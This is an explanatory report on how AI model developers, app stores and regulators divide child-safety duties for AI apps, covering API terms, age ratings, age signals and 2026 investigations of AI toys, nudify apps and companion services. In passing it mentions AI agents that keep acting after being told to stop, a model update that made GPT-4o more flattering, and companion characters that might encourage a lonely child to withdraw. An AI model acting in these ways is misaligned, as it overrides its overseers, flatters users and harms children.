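In its guidance, OpenAI tells builders not to process the personal data of children under 13, or under the local age of digital consent, without first setting up zero data retention. This rule covers a 13-year-old in Germany, where the age of digital consent is 16, but not one in the United States. The older Business Terms prohibited customers from sending OpenAI such children's personal information at all.

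The rule helps protect children's privacy. A child may tell a toy her name, her school and what her parents argue about, and OpenAI cannot later leak text it did not keep. But the same setting also removes conversation content from OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs, so OpenAI keeps less information about its youngest users than about others.

OpenAI's automated systems still check exchanges as they happen, and it can still block requests, labels or whole organisations. But its staff need a copy from the builder to read a flagged text conversation and check whether the software was right, or to look into one after a parent complains.

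According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the existing checks for these customers also judge each interaction separately. That makes gradual harm harder to notice. If a companion character spends several weeks encouraging a lonely child to avoid her friends, no single exchange may look bad enough for a filter to flag. Each request usually includes some of the earlier conversation, which helps, but an app may send only the most recent part or start a new conversation every day.

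A builder that uses OpenAI's zero data retention setting is responsible for its users' compliance with OpenAI's policies and must do any moderation and reporting that the law requires. OpenAI must approve the setting in advance, which gives it a chance to examine a children's product before the product handles any data. OpenAI's data documentation does not list the criteria for approval, so it is unclear whether OpenAI asks about filters or age checks.

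Zero data retention also limits how a builder can design its product, because OpenAI features that store conversations or files for the customer are not eligible. If a toy is supposed to remember a child from one day to the next, the builder has to keep that memory somewhere else, such as on its own servers. A small toy company, rather than OpenAI, may then hold the record of the child's conversations.

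In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a partial solution called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, while the text stays in storage that the customer controls or has encrypted with its own keys. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of a problem. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the text. This could detect the gradual harm to the lonely child, but OpenAI's examples were cyberattacks, repeated attempts to get past safeguards, and AI agents that keep acting after being told to stop. Customers with zero data retention also have to set up their own storage and meet other technical requirements, which may be too much for a one-person business.

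OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models. In one form of withdrawal, it keeps the content in encrypted logs that people don't review unless the law requires it. In another, used to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read content that the classifiers flag. Under a literal reading of the guidance, a builder serving young children would then have to switch to another model or stop processing the children's data.

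Anthropic's guidelines for products serving minors do not require zero data retention, and in some cases the company has required customers to accept retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that business customers had to accept 30 days of retention to use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic argued that it needed the data to detect attacks spread over several requests, and acknowledged that the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one. It later said it would soften the requirement by letting customers with zero-retention policies keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers.

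### From reviewing apps to monitoring traffic

OpenAI used to review apps before their builders could launch them. The changelog in its usage policies begins in February 2021, when OpenAI clarified that it did not permit tools for generating tweets and Instagram posts. The next month, it added detailed requirements for deciding individual cases. By November 2021, it had lists of uses it almost always approved and uses it did not allow.

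OpenAI ended this system in two steps. On 25 October 2022, it began letting builders go ahead without waiting for approval, as long as they submitted their apps and followed its policies. On 9 November, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, it stopped requiring them to register apps and said it would use automated and manual monitoring to find violations.

Monitoring has advantages over a review before launch. A builder can pass a review and then rewrite a character's instructions a month later, and no reviewer can predict everything users will try. Monitoring also works for far more apps than people could examine one by one. But registration required builders to tell OpenAI about their apps. Without it, OpenAI may have to work out from the traffic that a customer is making a toy for six-year-olds.

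The zero-retention rule matters more because OpenAI replaced advance review with monitoring in 2022, and it now asks builders of products for young children to adopt a setting that weakens that monitoring. OpenAI could partly make up for this if it uses the approval process for zero data retention to examine the product as well as the customer's privacy needs.

OpenAI still requires advance approval for a few uses. The 2025 policy required it for national security and intelligence work, and the November 2026 version adds law enforcement and model-access intermediaries, which are services that give other companies direct access to OpenAI's models. An app does not need approval merely because it uses an OpenAI model for its features, so the intermediary rule would apply to a service like OpenRouter but not to the builder of a companion app.

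A May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement already prohibited customers from reselling or leasing access to their accounts. The new policy lets intermediaries seek permission but does not specify what they have to prove, so OpenAI may or may not ask how they vet their own customers. Child safety may not have been the main motive for the new policy, because the same update clarified the restrictions on using OpenAI's models to train competing ones, and an intermediary can make it harder to see who is doing that.

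### How Anthropic, Google and xAI differ

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires products serving minors to comply with its separate guidelines. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*. Under the guidelines, organisations "should" add safeguards, which "may include" age verification, content filters, monitoring and educational resources. Anthropic may also provide a child-safety system prompt, but it warns that the prompt is not infallible.

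This wording makes it unclear whether age verification is compulsory. The enforcement rules suggest that it often is not. Anthropic may ask an organisation with a high rate of violations to adopt the safeguards if it has not already done so, and may suspend its account if it refuses or the violations continue. But a missing age check may not produce violations that Anthropic can detect, because a ten-year-old who chats to a companion character about her day generates the same kind of traffic as an adult.

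Anthropic has firmer rules on some other matters. Consumer chatbots must disclose that they are AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. A qualified person must review any AI diagnosis or treatment recommendation for a mental health condition before the user receives it, although general wellness content is exempt. Anthropic also prohibits sexually explicit content, including erotic chats, for users of all ages. A companion app that follows this rule can protect children from such content without having to identify them as children, an advantage over OpenAI's age-dependent rule.

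Anthropic restricts its own consumer services to adults. A 13-year-old therefore cannot have a Claude account but can use Claude through another company's tutoring app. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* justified opening the API to products for minors by citing benefits such as tutoring and test preparation.

Google, by contrast, offers its own Gemini app to teenagers, but its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) prohibit builders from using the API in any service that is "directed towards or is likely to be accessed by" people under 18. The 2024 version of the terms contained nearly identical wording.

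Google's rule covers an adults-only companion app that is popular with teenagers, which OpenAI's phrase "serving minors" might not cover. It also rules out useful products such as a homework helper for secondary schools. And it may discourage builders from checking who their users are, because a builder whose survey finds many 15-year-olds then has evidence that it is breaking its contract. Asking everyone to tick a box confirming their age produces no such evidence.

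xAI concentrates on passing its rules down the chain. xAI's *Terms of Service - Enterprise*, which now refer to the company as SpaceXSI, require customers to follow its acceptable use policy and to maintain legally enforceable terms with their own users. Those terms must be "no less protective" of SpaceXSI, so this clause measures them by how well they protect the developer, rather than the child using the app. An earlier version was for business users aged at least 18, which does not by itself settle how old the users of a customer's app must be.

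### When a builder buys access through a reseller

App builders keep their duties even if a reseller takes over the monitoring. Anthropic applies its usage policy to customers who get Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and to those customers' end users. A tutoring company that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock therefore has the same duties towards minors as one that uses Anthropic's own API.

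Enforcing those duties is more complicated on Bedrock. Anthropic does not see the traffic there, so it cannot calculate the violation rate that would normally prompt it to ask for better safeguards. It depends on AWS to notice and act on problems. AWS sees the requests but may know little about whether the company's users are children.

The table compares these arrangements for an app that serves minors. It leaves out the Gemini API because Google does not allow such apps to use it.

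| Task | OpenAI's API | Anthropic's API | Claude through Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check ages | Builder, where the law requires it or it is otherwise appropriate | Builder, as one of several suggested safeguards | Builder, under Anthropic's guidelines |
| Filter content | Builder; OpenAI also runs its own checks | Builder; Anthropic also blocks some outputs | Builder, under Anthropic's guidelines |
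| Monitor use | Builder; OpenAI, with limits under zero data retention | Builder; Anthropic | Builder; AWS |
| Respond to urgent cases | Builder | Builder | Builder |
| Explain that the product uses AI | Builder | Builder | Builder |
| Audit the builder | OpenAI, if it chooses | Anthropic, periodically | Anthropic, without seeing the traffic |
| Cut off access | OpenAI, for one user or the whole app | Anthropic | AWS |

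### Why open-weight licences are harder to enforce

These contracts bind app builders in practice mainly because builders need access to a model that runs on someone else's computers. When OpenAI or AWS withdraws that access, the app stops working until the builder finds a replacement.

Enforcement is harder when the customer has its own copy. OpenAI's service terms also cover software that customers install on their own machines, and require customers to delete every copy when the agreement ends. OpenAI may be unable to confirm that they have. But the terms allow customers to use the software only with OpenAI's online services, which OpenAI can switch off. An open-weight model, by contrast, can run without any service from its developer.

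Meta's licence for Llama 4, an open-weight model released in 2025, includes an acceptable use policy that prohibits exploiting children, among many other things. If a builder breaks the rules, Meta can terminate the licence, and the builder must then stop using the model and delete it. But if the builder doesn't delete its copy, the model keeps working.

Meta would then have to sue the builder. It would first have to find out that the app uses Llama, identify the person or company behind it, and gather evidence of the violation without access to the app's traffic. The builder might be anonymous or live in a country where a judgment is hard to enforce. A well-known company would probably comply with the licence to avoid a lawsuit and bad publicity, but someone running a nudify app under a false name has much less reason to fear either.

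Developers can still make safety work easier for builders. OpenAI's ready-made policies for teenagers work with gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model for classifying content, and with other reasoning models. A builder using Llama could download the policies and gpt-oss-safeguard and filter its app's conversations on its own machines, without sending a child's messages to OpenAI. The builder has no obligation to OpenAI to do so.

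## What app store rules require, and what they leave to self-declaration

The developer of an open-weight model has little power over a builder that runs the model on its own machines, but the builder still needs Apple's approval to put an app in the App Store and Google's to put one in Google Play. Both stores have rules for AI apps that apply whichever model the app uses. For age ratings, though, they rely mainly on what the builder tells them.

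### How an app gets its age rating

Apple's *Set an app age rating* describes a process that starts with a questionnaire, in which the builder reports which controls and capabilities the app has, such as parental controls or web browsing, and how often it contains different kinds of sensitive content. Apple turns the answers into a rating of 4+, 9+, 13+, 16+ or 18+, though a few countries have their own versions. The table shows some thresholds from Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* that matter for AI apps.

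| What the builder reports | Lowest possible rating |
|---|---|
| Users can message one another | 4+ |
| Health or wellness topics | 9+ |
| Infrequent mature or suggestive themes | 9+ |
| Infrequent sexual content, not explicit | 13+ |
| Infrequent medical or treatment information | 13+ |
| Frequent medical or treatment information | 16+ |
| Frequent mature or suggestive themes | 16+ |
| Frequent sexual content, not explicit | 18+ |
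| A virtual companion that engages in romance or sex | 18+ |
| Any graphic sexual content | Not allowed in the App Store |

The builder can raise the calculated rating but cannot lower it. If the app's own terms set a higher minimum age, the builder must raise the rating to match.

None of Apple's categories covers AI chatbots in general, and "messaging and chat" refers to users communicating with one another. 9to5Mac reported that Apple's 2025 ratings overhaul told builders to count "AI assistants and chatbot functionality" when judging how often sensitive content appears. Frequency is harder to judge for a chatbot than for a game with a fixed script, because a chatbot's replies depend on the user and on a model that another company may have trained. The builder would have to test many conversations to give a good answer. Apple's definitions also don't specify how often content must appear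 to count as frequent. If the builder of an AI friend reports no sensitive content, the app is rated 4+ unless its terms set a higher age.

Google Play also uses a questionnaire, but other organisations issue the ratings. According to Capgo, which sells tools for app builders, the builder answers one set of questions from the International Age Rating Coalition. Regional bodies, such as the ESRB in North America and PEGI in Europe, then rate the app.

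Apple's *App Review Guidelines* tell builders to answer the age-rating questions honestly and warn that a wrong rating could prompt an inquiry from regulators. A careless or dishonest builder may still get a low rating. *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), an investigation by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, found that test accounts for a 13-year-old could download dozens of nudify apps, and it blames self-reporting for much of the problem. Parental controls can't make up for a false rating, because they use that rating to decide what to block.

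### What reviewers can catch

Apple says that experts review every app and that it scans each one for malware. The builder must give reviewers a working account, keep its servers running during the review and explain any features that are not obvious. A reviewer can therefore talk to a companion character and see how it responds. But the guidelines contain no general requirement to submit the system prompt, name the model or provide safety test results.

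A builder that releases a new version of an app must submit it for review and describe its new features in specific terms. But much of an AI app runs on servers rather than on the phone, so the builder can rewrite a character's instructions, turn off a filter or switch to another company's model without sending Apple anything. Apple prohibits apps from downloading code that changes their features, but a system prompt is text and can stay on the server. Apple's ban on undocumented features would cover a secret romantic mode, but it is less clear whether the ban covers a new model that makes an existing character more flirtatious.

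An app's behavior may also change because the company that supplies its model updates that model. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o more flattering, for example, could have changed apps using the model without their builders doing anything or Apple having a new version to review.

Some builders hide features deliberately. The Mac developer Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes a WIRED investigation of a network of more than 400 connected apps and web domains, many posing as everyday services such as language tuition. When someone downloaded one of these apps, it sent details such as the user's location and language to a server, which determined whether the app showed a harmless version or one that made explicit images from users' photos. Arriving through an ad on a Meta platform seemed to be one trigger for the explicit version. A reviewer who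 opened the app in the ordinary way could have seen only the harmless version.

According to Mendes (2026), in *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*, Apple rewrote its rule on hidden features on 16 October 2026. The new guideline, 2.5.19, explicitly bars a builder from misrepresenting an app during review and changing it after approval. Apple described this as clarifying a longstanding ban. Tsai argues that a clearer ban doesn't help reviewers detect this deception, and that they can only punish it afterwards. That seems right when a server shows reviewers a different app from the one users get, although repeated checks from ordinary users' accounts could help Apple find out sooner.

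Harsher punishment can also harm honest developers. Phillip Shoemaker, a former head of App Review whom Tsai quotes, says he deliberately kept the guidelines vague so that reviewers could judge new kinds of app. He thinks this vagueness becomes a trap when Apple closes an account without explaining what the developer did wrong. He describes one case in which the termination letter to the developer of an AI photo app named no app, version or date.

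### Apple's rules for AI apps

Apple applies several older rules to AI apps. An app with user-generated content must filter objectionable material, let users report it, respond to reports in a "timely" way, block abusive users and publish contact details. In June 2026 Apple added a procedure for violations, quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). If Apple finds prohibited content, it asks the builder to remove it and provide a plan for complying in future. Depending on the response, Apple may take the app down until the builder can show improvement. In egregious or repeated cases, it can remove the app immediately and expel the builder from its developer programme.

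The October update states that these moderation duties include nonconsensual intimate imagery, AI-generated or not. Builders must prevent such images as well as remove them. Apple had already banned pornographic apps, including nudify apps, so the main addition is an explicit duty for apps with a legitimate purpose, such as a photo editor that a user could misuse. Apple announced the update three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the group's findings.

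A separate guideline covers chatbots, plug-ins and small games that an app offers outside the software Apple reviews. The app's builder is responsible for all of them and must provide the same filtering, reporting and blocking. It must also identify any that exceed the app's age rating and restrict access to them by "verified or declared age". Apple applies the same age rule to apps where users create content for one another, which could include a companion app with thousands of user-made characters. Since a declared age is enough, asking users to type a birth year would seem to comply.

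Since November 2025 (Sifaoui, 2025, *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software*), Apple's guidelines have also required builders to disclose when they share personal data with third parties, including "third-party AI", and to get the user's explicit permission. The builder of the 13-year-old's companion app would need her permission before sending her personal data to OpenAI. The request could tell her that another company is involved, but it wouldn't make the model's answers safer.

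Apple is stricter about apps in its Kids Category, which may not send personally identifiable information to third parties. A young child talking to an AI character may well type her name or school, so a builder whose app sends messages to another company's model would struggle to follow this rule. Following it would be easier if the model ran on the phone. However, a builder can stay out of the category as long as the app's name, icon and description do not imply that children are the main audience.

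### Google's rule on AI-generated content

Google Play introduced its first separate policy for generative AI in October 2023, according to 9to5Google's *Google Play requiring gen AI apps to let you easily report offensive* (2023). The current version, Google's *AI-Generated Content*, requires developers to prevent their apps from generating prohibited material, such as content that exploits children. Apps must also let users report offensive content without leaving the app.

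User reports go to the app's builder. Google says builders "should" use them to improve their filters, but its policy sets no deadline for reading them and includes no instruction to pass serious ones on to Google or the model developer. A companion app could include a report button and still have nobody on duty when a user reports a character for encouraging self-harm.

Google says in its explanation of its AI app policy that developers are responsible for what their apps generate. Its examples of violations include nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, content that encourages self-harm and apps "primarily intended to be sexually gratifying". The policy covers chatbot apps in which conversation is a central feature, apps that generate images, and apps that imitate real people in audio or video. It exempts apps that only summarise other material and productivity apps that use AI to improve an existing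 feature, such as drafting emails. Google's general rules still apply to those apps.

### Adult ratings for romantic companions

On 2 November 2026 Apple told builders they would have to declare whether their apps include dating or relationship features. The category includes virtual companions that engage users in sexual or romantic content, "whether scripted or generated". Apps with these features receive a rating of at least 18+. Builders have been able to make the declaration since 16 November, and every app must have one by 12 January 2027. Apple's notice gives no penalty for missing the deadline. Apple blocked updates to an app until its builder had answered an earlier set of questions, which were due in January 2026.

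Apple's 18+ rule applies even if romance is only a small part of the app, according to Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026). Apple had not confirmed how it would rate Character.AI or Replika, two well-known companion apps.

The right answer is obvious for an app that sells AI girlfriends. It is less clear for a character that the builder describes as a friend but that will flirt if a user persists. The builder has to decide whether such a character "engages" users in romance, and it has a commercial reason to say no, because it would lose teenage users with an 18+ rating. The rule doesn't cover a companion that never flirts, even if it encourages a lonely child to spend every evening with it.

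Apple's approach also gives builders less reason to separate adults from teenagers inside one app. If a builder uses age information to show romantic characters only to adults, Apple's published categories provide no lower rating for doing so. The builder would have to accept an 18+ rating, drop the romantic characters or put them in a separate app. The categories do provide a lower rating for social media if the builder declares that it has disabled the feature for users under 13.

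In October 2025, Google announced that dating, matchmaking and real-money gambling apps would have to use a Google Play feature that blocks minors. It extended the requirement to anonymous and random chat apps in August 2026, after announcing the change in July. Google has clarified that apps in which dating is incidental can use their own effective age checks instead. Romance with an AI character does not clearly fall under any of these categories.

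An app's age rating could also help model developers enforce their contracts. Google bans the use of the Gemini API for services that minors are likely to use, so a 13+ rating on a companion app built on Gemini would be a warning sign. But Google would first have to work out which app the API customer makes.

### What an app must do with an age signal

An age signal describes the user, unlike an age rating, which describes the app. Apple's Declared Age Range gives the builder the user's age range and the source of that information. k-ID, which provides age-checking software, lists three possible sources in iOS 26.5 and later: the user's own declaration, a guardian's declaration, or a confirmed age, which k-ID accepts as verified.

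Google's equivalent, Play Age Signals, uses age bands of 0–12, 13–15, 16–17 and 18+ by default, according to Android Authority. It was available in Brazil by July 2026, when TechRepublic's *Google Plans Global Rollout of Privacy-Focused Age Signals API* (2026) reported plans to extend it worldwide later in the year. Google's *Request age signals* describes the steps:

1. The app asks Google Play for access to the user's age signal.
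2. Google Play checks whether a law requires sharing. If not, the user's or parent's settings decide, and Google may ask an unsupervised user for permission.
3. The app learns that the signal is available, that it is not, or that the user must first verify her age in the Play Store.
4. If the signal is available, the app can request the lower and upper ends of the age range and the source of the information.

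After that, Google tells builders, "you can decide how to handle the response". It also makes them "responsible for providing age-appropriate experiences", but its documentation does not specify what a 14-year-old may see in a companion app. A builder that receives no signal must decide how to treat the user. If it treats the user as an adult, a teenager can get the adult version by declining to share her age.

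Apple's rules generally treat Declared Age Range as one of several ways to check age, and builders have been unsure whether it is compulsory. In *Declared Age Range usage and requirements*, a post on Apple's developer forum, one builder asks whether anything has changed, having found no announcement of a change. Apple does require the tool in one case, when a builder claims to disable social media features for users under 13. The builder must then at least request the user's age range before turning those features on.

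State law can add to these duties. In Texas, a law that has covered new Apple accounts since June 2026 requires a parent's consent when a minor downloads an app and when the app changes significantly. Apple provides a tool for requesting consent but leaves the builder to decide which changes are significant. A builder that gives a homework helper a flirtatious personality would itself have to recognise that the change requires a parent's consent.

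Both signals depend on the account, so if a child uses her mother's phone, even an accurate signal gives the mother's age. Signals that rely on self-declaration can also be wrong because the user may have entered a false birthdate when she opened the account.

### What Apple's rejection figures measure

Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025, or about 25,000 a day, and rejected 2,093,244 of them (23%), according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. It cited its safety guidelines in 151,159 rejections.

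These figures count submissions, not different apps. A builder may submit the same app several times, and Apple later approved 387,087 submissions that it had first rejected. One submission can also break several rules, so the five main sections of the guidelines account for about 2.7 million citations, considerably more than the number of rejected submissions. In October 2026 Apple said it had prevented "over 150K apps with safety issues" from reaching customers the previous year. If that claim rests on the 151,159 rejections, the number of apps kept from customers is probably lower, because some rejections were of repeat submissions and some apps may have reached customers after the builder fixed the problem.

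The safety category also differs from what people usually mean by "safety". It includes missing contact details and prank-call apps. Apple puts its rules on honest age ratings and hidden features under "performance", alongside crashes and unfinished software, and its rule on sharing data with third-party AI under "legal". These totals therefore don't show how many AI apps Apple rejected for endangering children.

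Apple's rejection figures don't show how many unsafe apps reviewers missed. Apple would report the same 151,159 rejections whether reviewers had caught 99% of unsafe submissions and missed about 1,500, or caught half and missed about 151,000. To estimate the failure rate, someone would need to test a random sample of approved apps as ordinary users, including some time after approval.

Apple's removal figures are similarly hard to interpret. Apple removed 166,899 apps in 2025, more than half of them for fraud and most of the rest because they were outdated. It cited sexual or pornographic content for 360 removals and user-generated content for 241. These low numbers could mean that few such apps got into the store, or that Apple found few of those that did.

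### How the stores divide the work with builders

The table shows the usual division of work for an AI app in either store, leaving aside extra duties imposed by law.

| Task | Part | Store | App builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Assess the user | Holds the age on the account, sometimes verified | Chooses whether to run its own check |
| Age | Send a signal | Shares an age range, if the user or parent allows it | Requests the range |
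| Age | Rate the app | Applies a rating system | Reports what the app contains |
| Age | Enforce the limit | Blocks some downloads | Restricts features and content inside the app |
| Moderation | Set rules | Bans certain apps and content | Writes rules for its own users |
| Moderation | Detect problems | Reviews the app and investigates reported violations | Filters content |
| Incident response | Receive reports | Accepts complaints about apps | Provides a reporting tool and handles the reports |
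| Incident response | Stop and repair | Removes the app or demands changes | Removes content, blocks users and fixes the app |

Builders can also avoid parts of this system. In the European Union and Japan, they can distribute iPhone apps outside the App Store. Apple still checks these apps, but against a shorter list of rules. In February 2026 that list included honest age ratings and the ban on hidden features, but not the App Store's rules on pornography or on filtering user-generated content. The October update added that Apple would also block apps distributed outside the App Store if they facilitate child exploitation. A companion service that runs in a web browser needs no store approval.

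Removing an app is the stores' strongest response to an incident, but it mainly stops new downloads. The Tech Transparency Project found that nudify apps still worked on its test phones after Apple and Google removed them from their stores. If an installed app depends on a rented model, stopping it requires the builder to shut it down or a company that supplies its model or servers to cut it off.

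## Field tests and regulators' inquiries

Model developers' contracts and app store rules both depend on app builders to describe their products honestly and to protect the children who use them. Four investigations published in 2026 checked parts of this arrangement by looking at how model developers admit new builders, which apps a teenager can download, which safeguards companion apps use, and whether models behave differently through an API than in their developers' own apps.

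### Signing up to build a toy

For *Not for Kids. Found in Toys* (March 2026), R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich of the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested what model developers ask before letting a toy maker use their models. The group signed up for developer access with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. It registered as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, and most of the companies asked only for an email address, a credit card and a ticked box accepting their terms.

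Of the five companies, only Anthropic asked how the group planned to use its models and whether the product was for minors. The other four asked "no substantive vetting questions", Landymore reported in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. The researchers then built chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the five platforms, each in less than 15 minutes.

Anthropic's question did not stop the project. Asking a question can help a model developer decide which customers to watch, but it excludes no one unless someone reads the answer and is prepared to refuse the applicant. Applicants can also lie. The other four companies did not ask, but they had a clue because the applicant's name included the word "toy".

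Cross told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who has said they want to make a product for children. Such a list would cost little, and OpenAI could use it to identify organisations it might want to audit.

OpenAI replied that its rules apply to every developer using its API, that it acts against those who break them, and that it runs classifiers to help protect minors. This fairly describes how OpenAI has worked since 2022, when it stopped reviewing apps before launch, but it doesn't answer the criticism about sign-up, because classifiers work on traffic once a product is running. The group's imitation toys had no child users and can't have produced much traffic, so the test could not show whether OpenAI would have caught a harmful toy later.

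The group also looked at what happened after OpenAI banned FoloToy, the maker of the Kumma bear. FoloToy still advertised access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models, but OpenAI told the group that the ban remained in force. Landymore suggests that FoloToy may have been lying, opened a new account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. In the last case, the advertisement would also be false, because GPT-5.1 is not an open-weight model. FoloToy could also have bought access through a reseller. A stricter identity check at sign-up would help prevent a second account but not a false advertisement.

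Google's terms prohibit using its API for services aimed at under-18s, but the group found at least five toys online whose sellers claimed to use Gemini models. Those claims are the only evidence of which models the toys use. If they are true, Google could have found some of the customers breaking its terms by searching online toy listings.

Cross's broader objection is that companies that offer no child-safe chatbot themselves let anyone with a credit card build a chatbot for children from the same technology. A model developer could reply that a builder can make a toy safer than a general chatbot by limiting it to a few subjects and filtering what it says. Anthropic made a similar argument when it opened its API to tutoring apps. The argument works only if builders add those protections, and four of the five companies asked nothing at sign-up about whether a builder intended to.

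### A 13-year-old's account in two app stores

In October 2026 the Tech Transparency Project published its test of whether a child could get nudify apps from Apple's and Google's stores. It created four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy in the United States, two with each company. It turned on parental controls for one of the two accounts at each company, which limited the boy to apps rated for his age and required a parent's account to approve downloads and purchases. Neither company required or suggested these controls during setup.

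The researchers ran the same 14 searches from every account and tested the first 15 apps that each search returned, using AI-generated pictures of fictional women. Apple blocked five of the searches and Google blocked four, but the rest led to apps that could produce nude or sexualised images. The table shows how many of these apps each account could reach, according to EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026).

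| Account | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 61 | 47 |
| Parental controls on | 24 | 51 |

These counts add up to 183 but cover only 135 different apps, because some apps turned up on more than one account. In Apple's store, the account with parental controls reached 37 fewer apps than the default account. In Google's store, it reached four more, so the controls had no visible effect there.

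The results in the lower row depend on the researchers' decision, when acting as the parent, to approve every download that the store's rating made available to a 13-year-old. A more suspicious parent might have refused some of these apps, but the ratings gave little reason for suspicion. Képernyőidő's *Négyéveseknek is ajánlott volt olyan alkalmazás, amellyel hamis meztelen képeket lehet készíteni* (2026), a Hungarian account of the investigation, describes an app rated 4+ in Apple's store that produced a fully nude image. After the researchers contacted the developer, it said it had tightened its filters and requested a higher rating.

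Some apps looked like harmless photo editors until the user paid for a subscription. The researchers bought subscriptions with gift cards in apps that the parent's account had already approved, and that account received no alert. Apple said the purchases should have required approval and that it was investigating. If they should have, the fault was in Apple's own controls, and an honest rating from the app's builder would not have fixed it.

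Ads for these apps also appeared on the test accounts, 13 on the Apple accounts and five on the Google accounts. For some of the ads, the researchers could not tell whether the company itself or an outside advertising network had supplied them.

Apple told the group that it prohibits nudify apps and removes developers who add such features after review, a practice it called "bait-and-switch". Google said it had suspended violating apps and restricted related searches. By 28 September Apple had removed 25 of the apps and Google six, but the removed apps all still worked on the test phones.

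Apple's explanation may be right for some apps, but the researchers found the features by using the apps as a customer would, and Apple could run the same test after approval. During an earlier investigation, Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, Google said that the International Age Rating Coalition, not Google, sets apps' age ratings. Because the coalition relies on builders' answers, responsibility for a wrong rating falls on the builder.

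EconoTimes notes that the test used simulated accounts and pictures of adults, and did not measure how many teenagers use these apps or whether they make images of other children. The researchers also looked for the apps deliberately, so their counts show what a boy with the same intention could get. Apart from the advertisements, the counts are little evidence of what he would come across by accident.

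### What 5.5 billion downloads measure

Using estimates from the analytics firm AppMagic, the Tech Transparency Project also reported that the 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. Both figures cover every download of each app worldwide, whatever the person wanted it for, so they don't measure how much people use nudify features.

The group counted any app that could show a clothed woman in a bikini or lingerie, including popular general-purpose photo and video editors. The 5.5 billion figure therefore includes people who downloaded an editor to trim a video. Apple objected to calling some of these editing features nudification, and the group did not say how many of the 135 apps could produce fully nude images.

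The total depends heavily on which apps are in the list, as the group's earlier figures show. In January 2026, Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* counted 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. Some apps may have been in both stores, so the list had between 55 and 102 different apps. The October list was at most two and a half times as long but had nearly eight times the downloads and 33 times the revenue, probably because it included a few extremely popular apps.

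The larger figure, $3.9 billion, is the total revenue of the nudify apps, of which Apple and Google take a share. Much of it probably came from customers who never made a sexual image. Campaigners have nonetheless used it as a measure of profit from abuse. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) describes it as revenue that the two companies made from nudify apps.

Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 apps that swap one person's face for another's and found that 109 of them (70%) could produce nude deepfakes, according to beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026). Another 16 refused some attempts but not all.

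In Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*, Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, said that the underlying AI models were not designed to avoid this use, and that neither the app developers nor Apple or Google were taking the necessary precautions. The model developers, the app developers and the app stores could each have prevented many of the images.

### Four companion apps answer a regulator

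Outsiders can test an app without its builder's help, but they can't see how many moderators the builder employs or which filters it runs. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, can demand this information. In October 2025, it sent legal notices to the companies behind four companion apps (Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi) asking about their practices from July to September. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* summarises their answers.

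All four services relied on app store ratings, users' self-reported ages, or both. eSafety considered neither method reliable. At the time, Apple's age restrictions worked only if a parent had turned on parental controls. Store ratings are also based partly on builders' own answers to the stores' questions.

Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi said they banned or suspended the underage users they detected, while Chai took no action.

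The table shows some of the other answers. "Outside models" are models that another company or a volunteer community trained and adapted, including some that the app builder then adapted further.

| Service | Safety staff | Outside models, as a share of all its models | Checks on what the models produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 37 | About two thirds | On all relevant models |
| Chai | 6.5 | A little over half | On all relevant models except one that an outside partner hosted |
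| Nomi | None dedicated; 7 employees in total | About five sixths | On half of its models, for child sexual abuse material |
| Chub AI | None dedicated | All | None |

Nomi said its employees shared the safety work. Character.AI's 37 people included 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors. eSafety thought that number was low for a service with so many users.

Chub AI did not check what its models produced. It tried to choose models that it believed were less likely to generate adult content, so it relied on whoever had trained them to prevent it. All of its models were community versions, whose makers generally cannot see how an app uses them. If a model produced something harmful, probably only the user would know.

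An outside partner hosted one of Chai's models and, according to Chai's answers, was responsible for the model's safety mechanisms. The partner checked users' messages but not the model's replies, so it could block requests for prohibited content but would miss replies in which a character raised a sexual subject after an innocent message.

This model was about 11% of those Chai used, probably one of nine, but that percentage does not indicate how many conversations it handled.

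eSafety accepts that a builder may not know what data went into another company's model. It still holds the builder responsible for filtering what users send and what the model returns, because the builder can do both without that knowledge.

The answers about incident response were also poor. Neither Chai nor Nomi said that it reported child sexual abuse material to the police or to NCMEC, the American reporting centre. Character.AI reported known abuse images that users uploaded, but not users' attempts to generate new material. Nomi gave seven-day suspensions to users who repeatedly requested such material, which eSafety considered inadequate.

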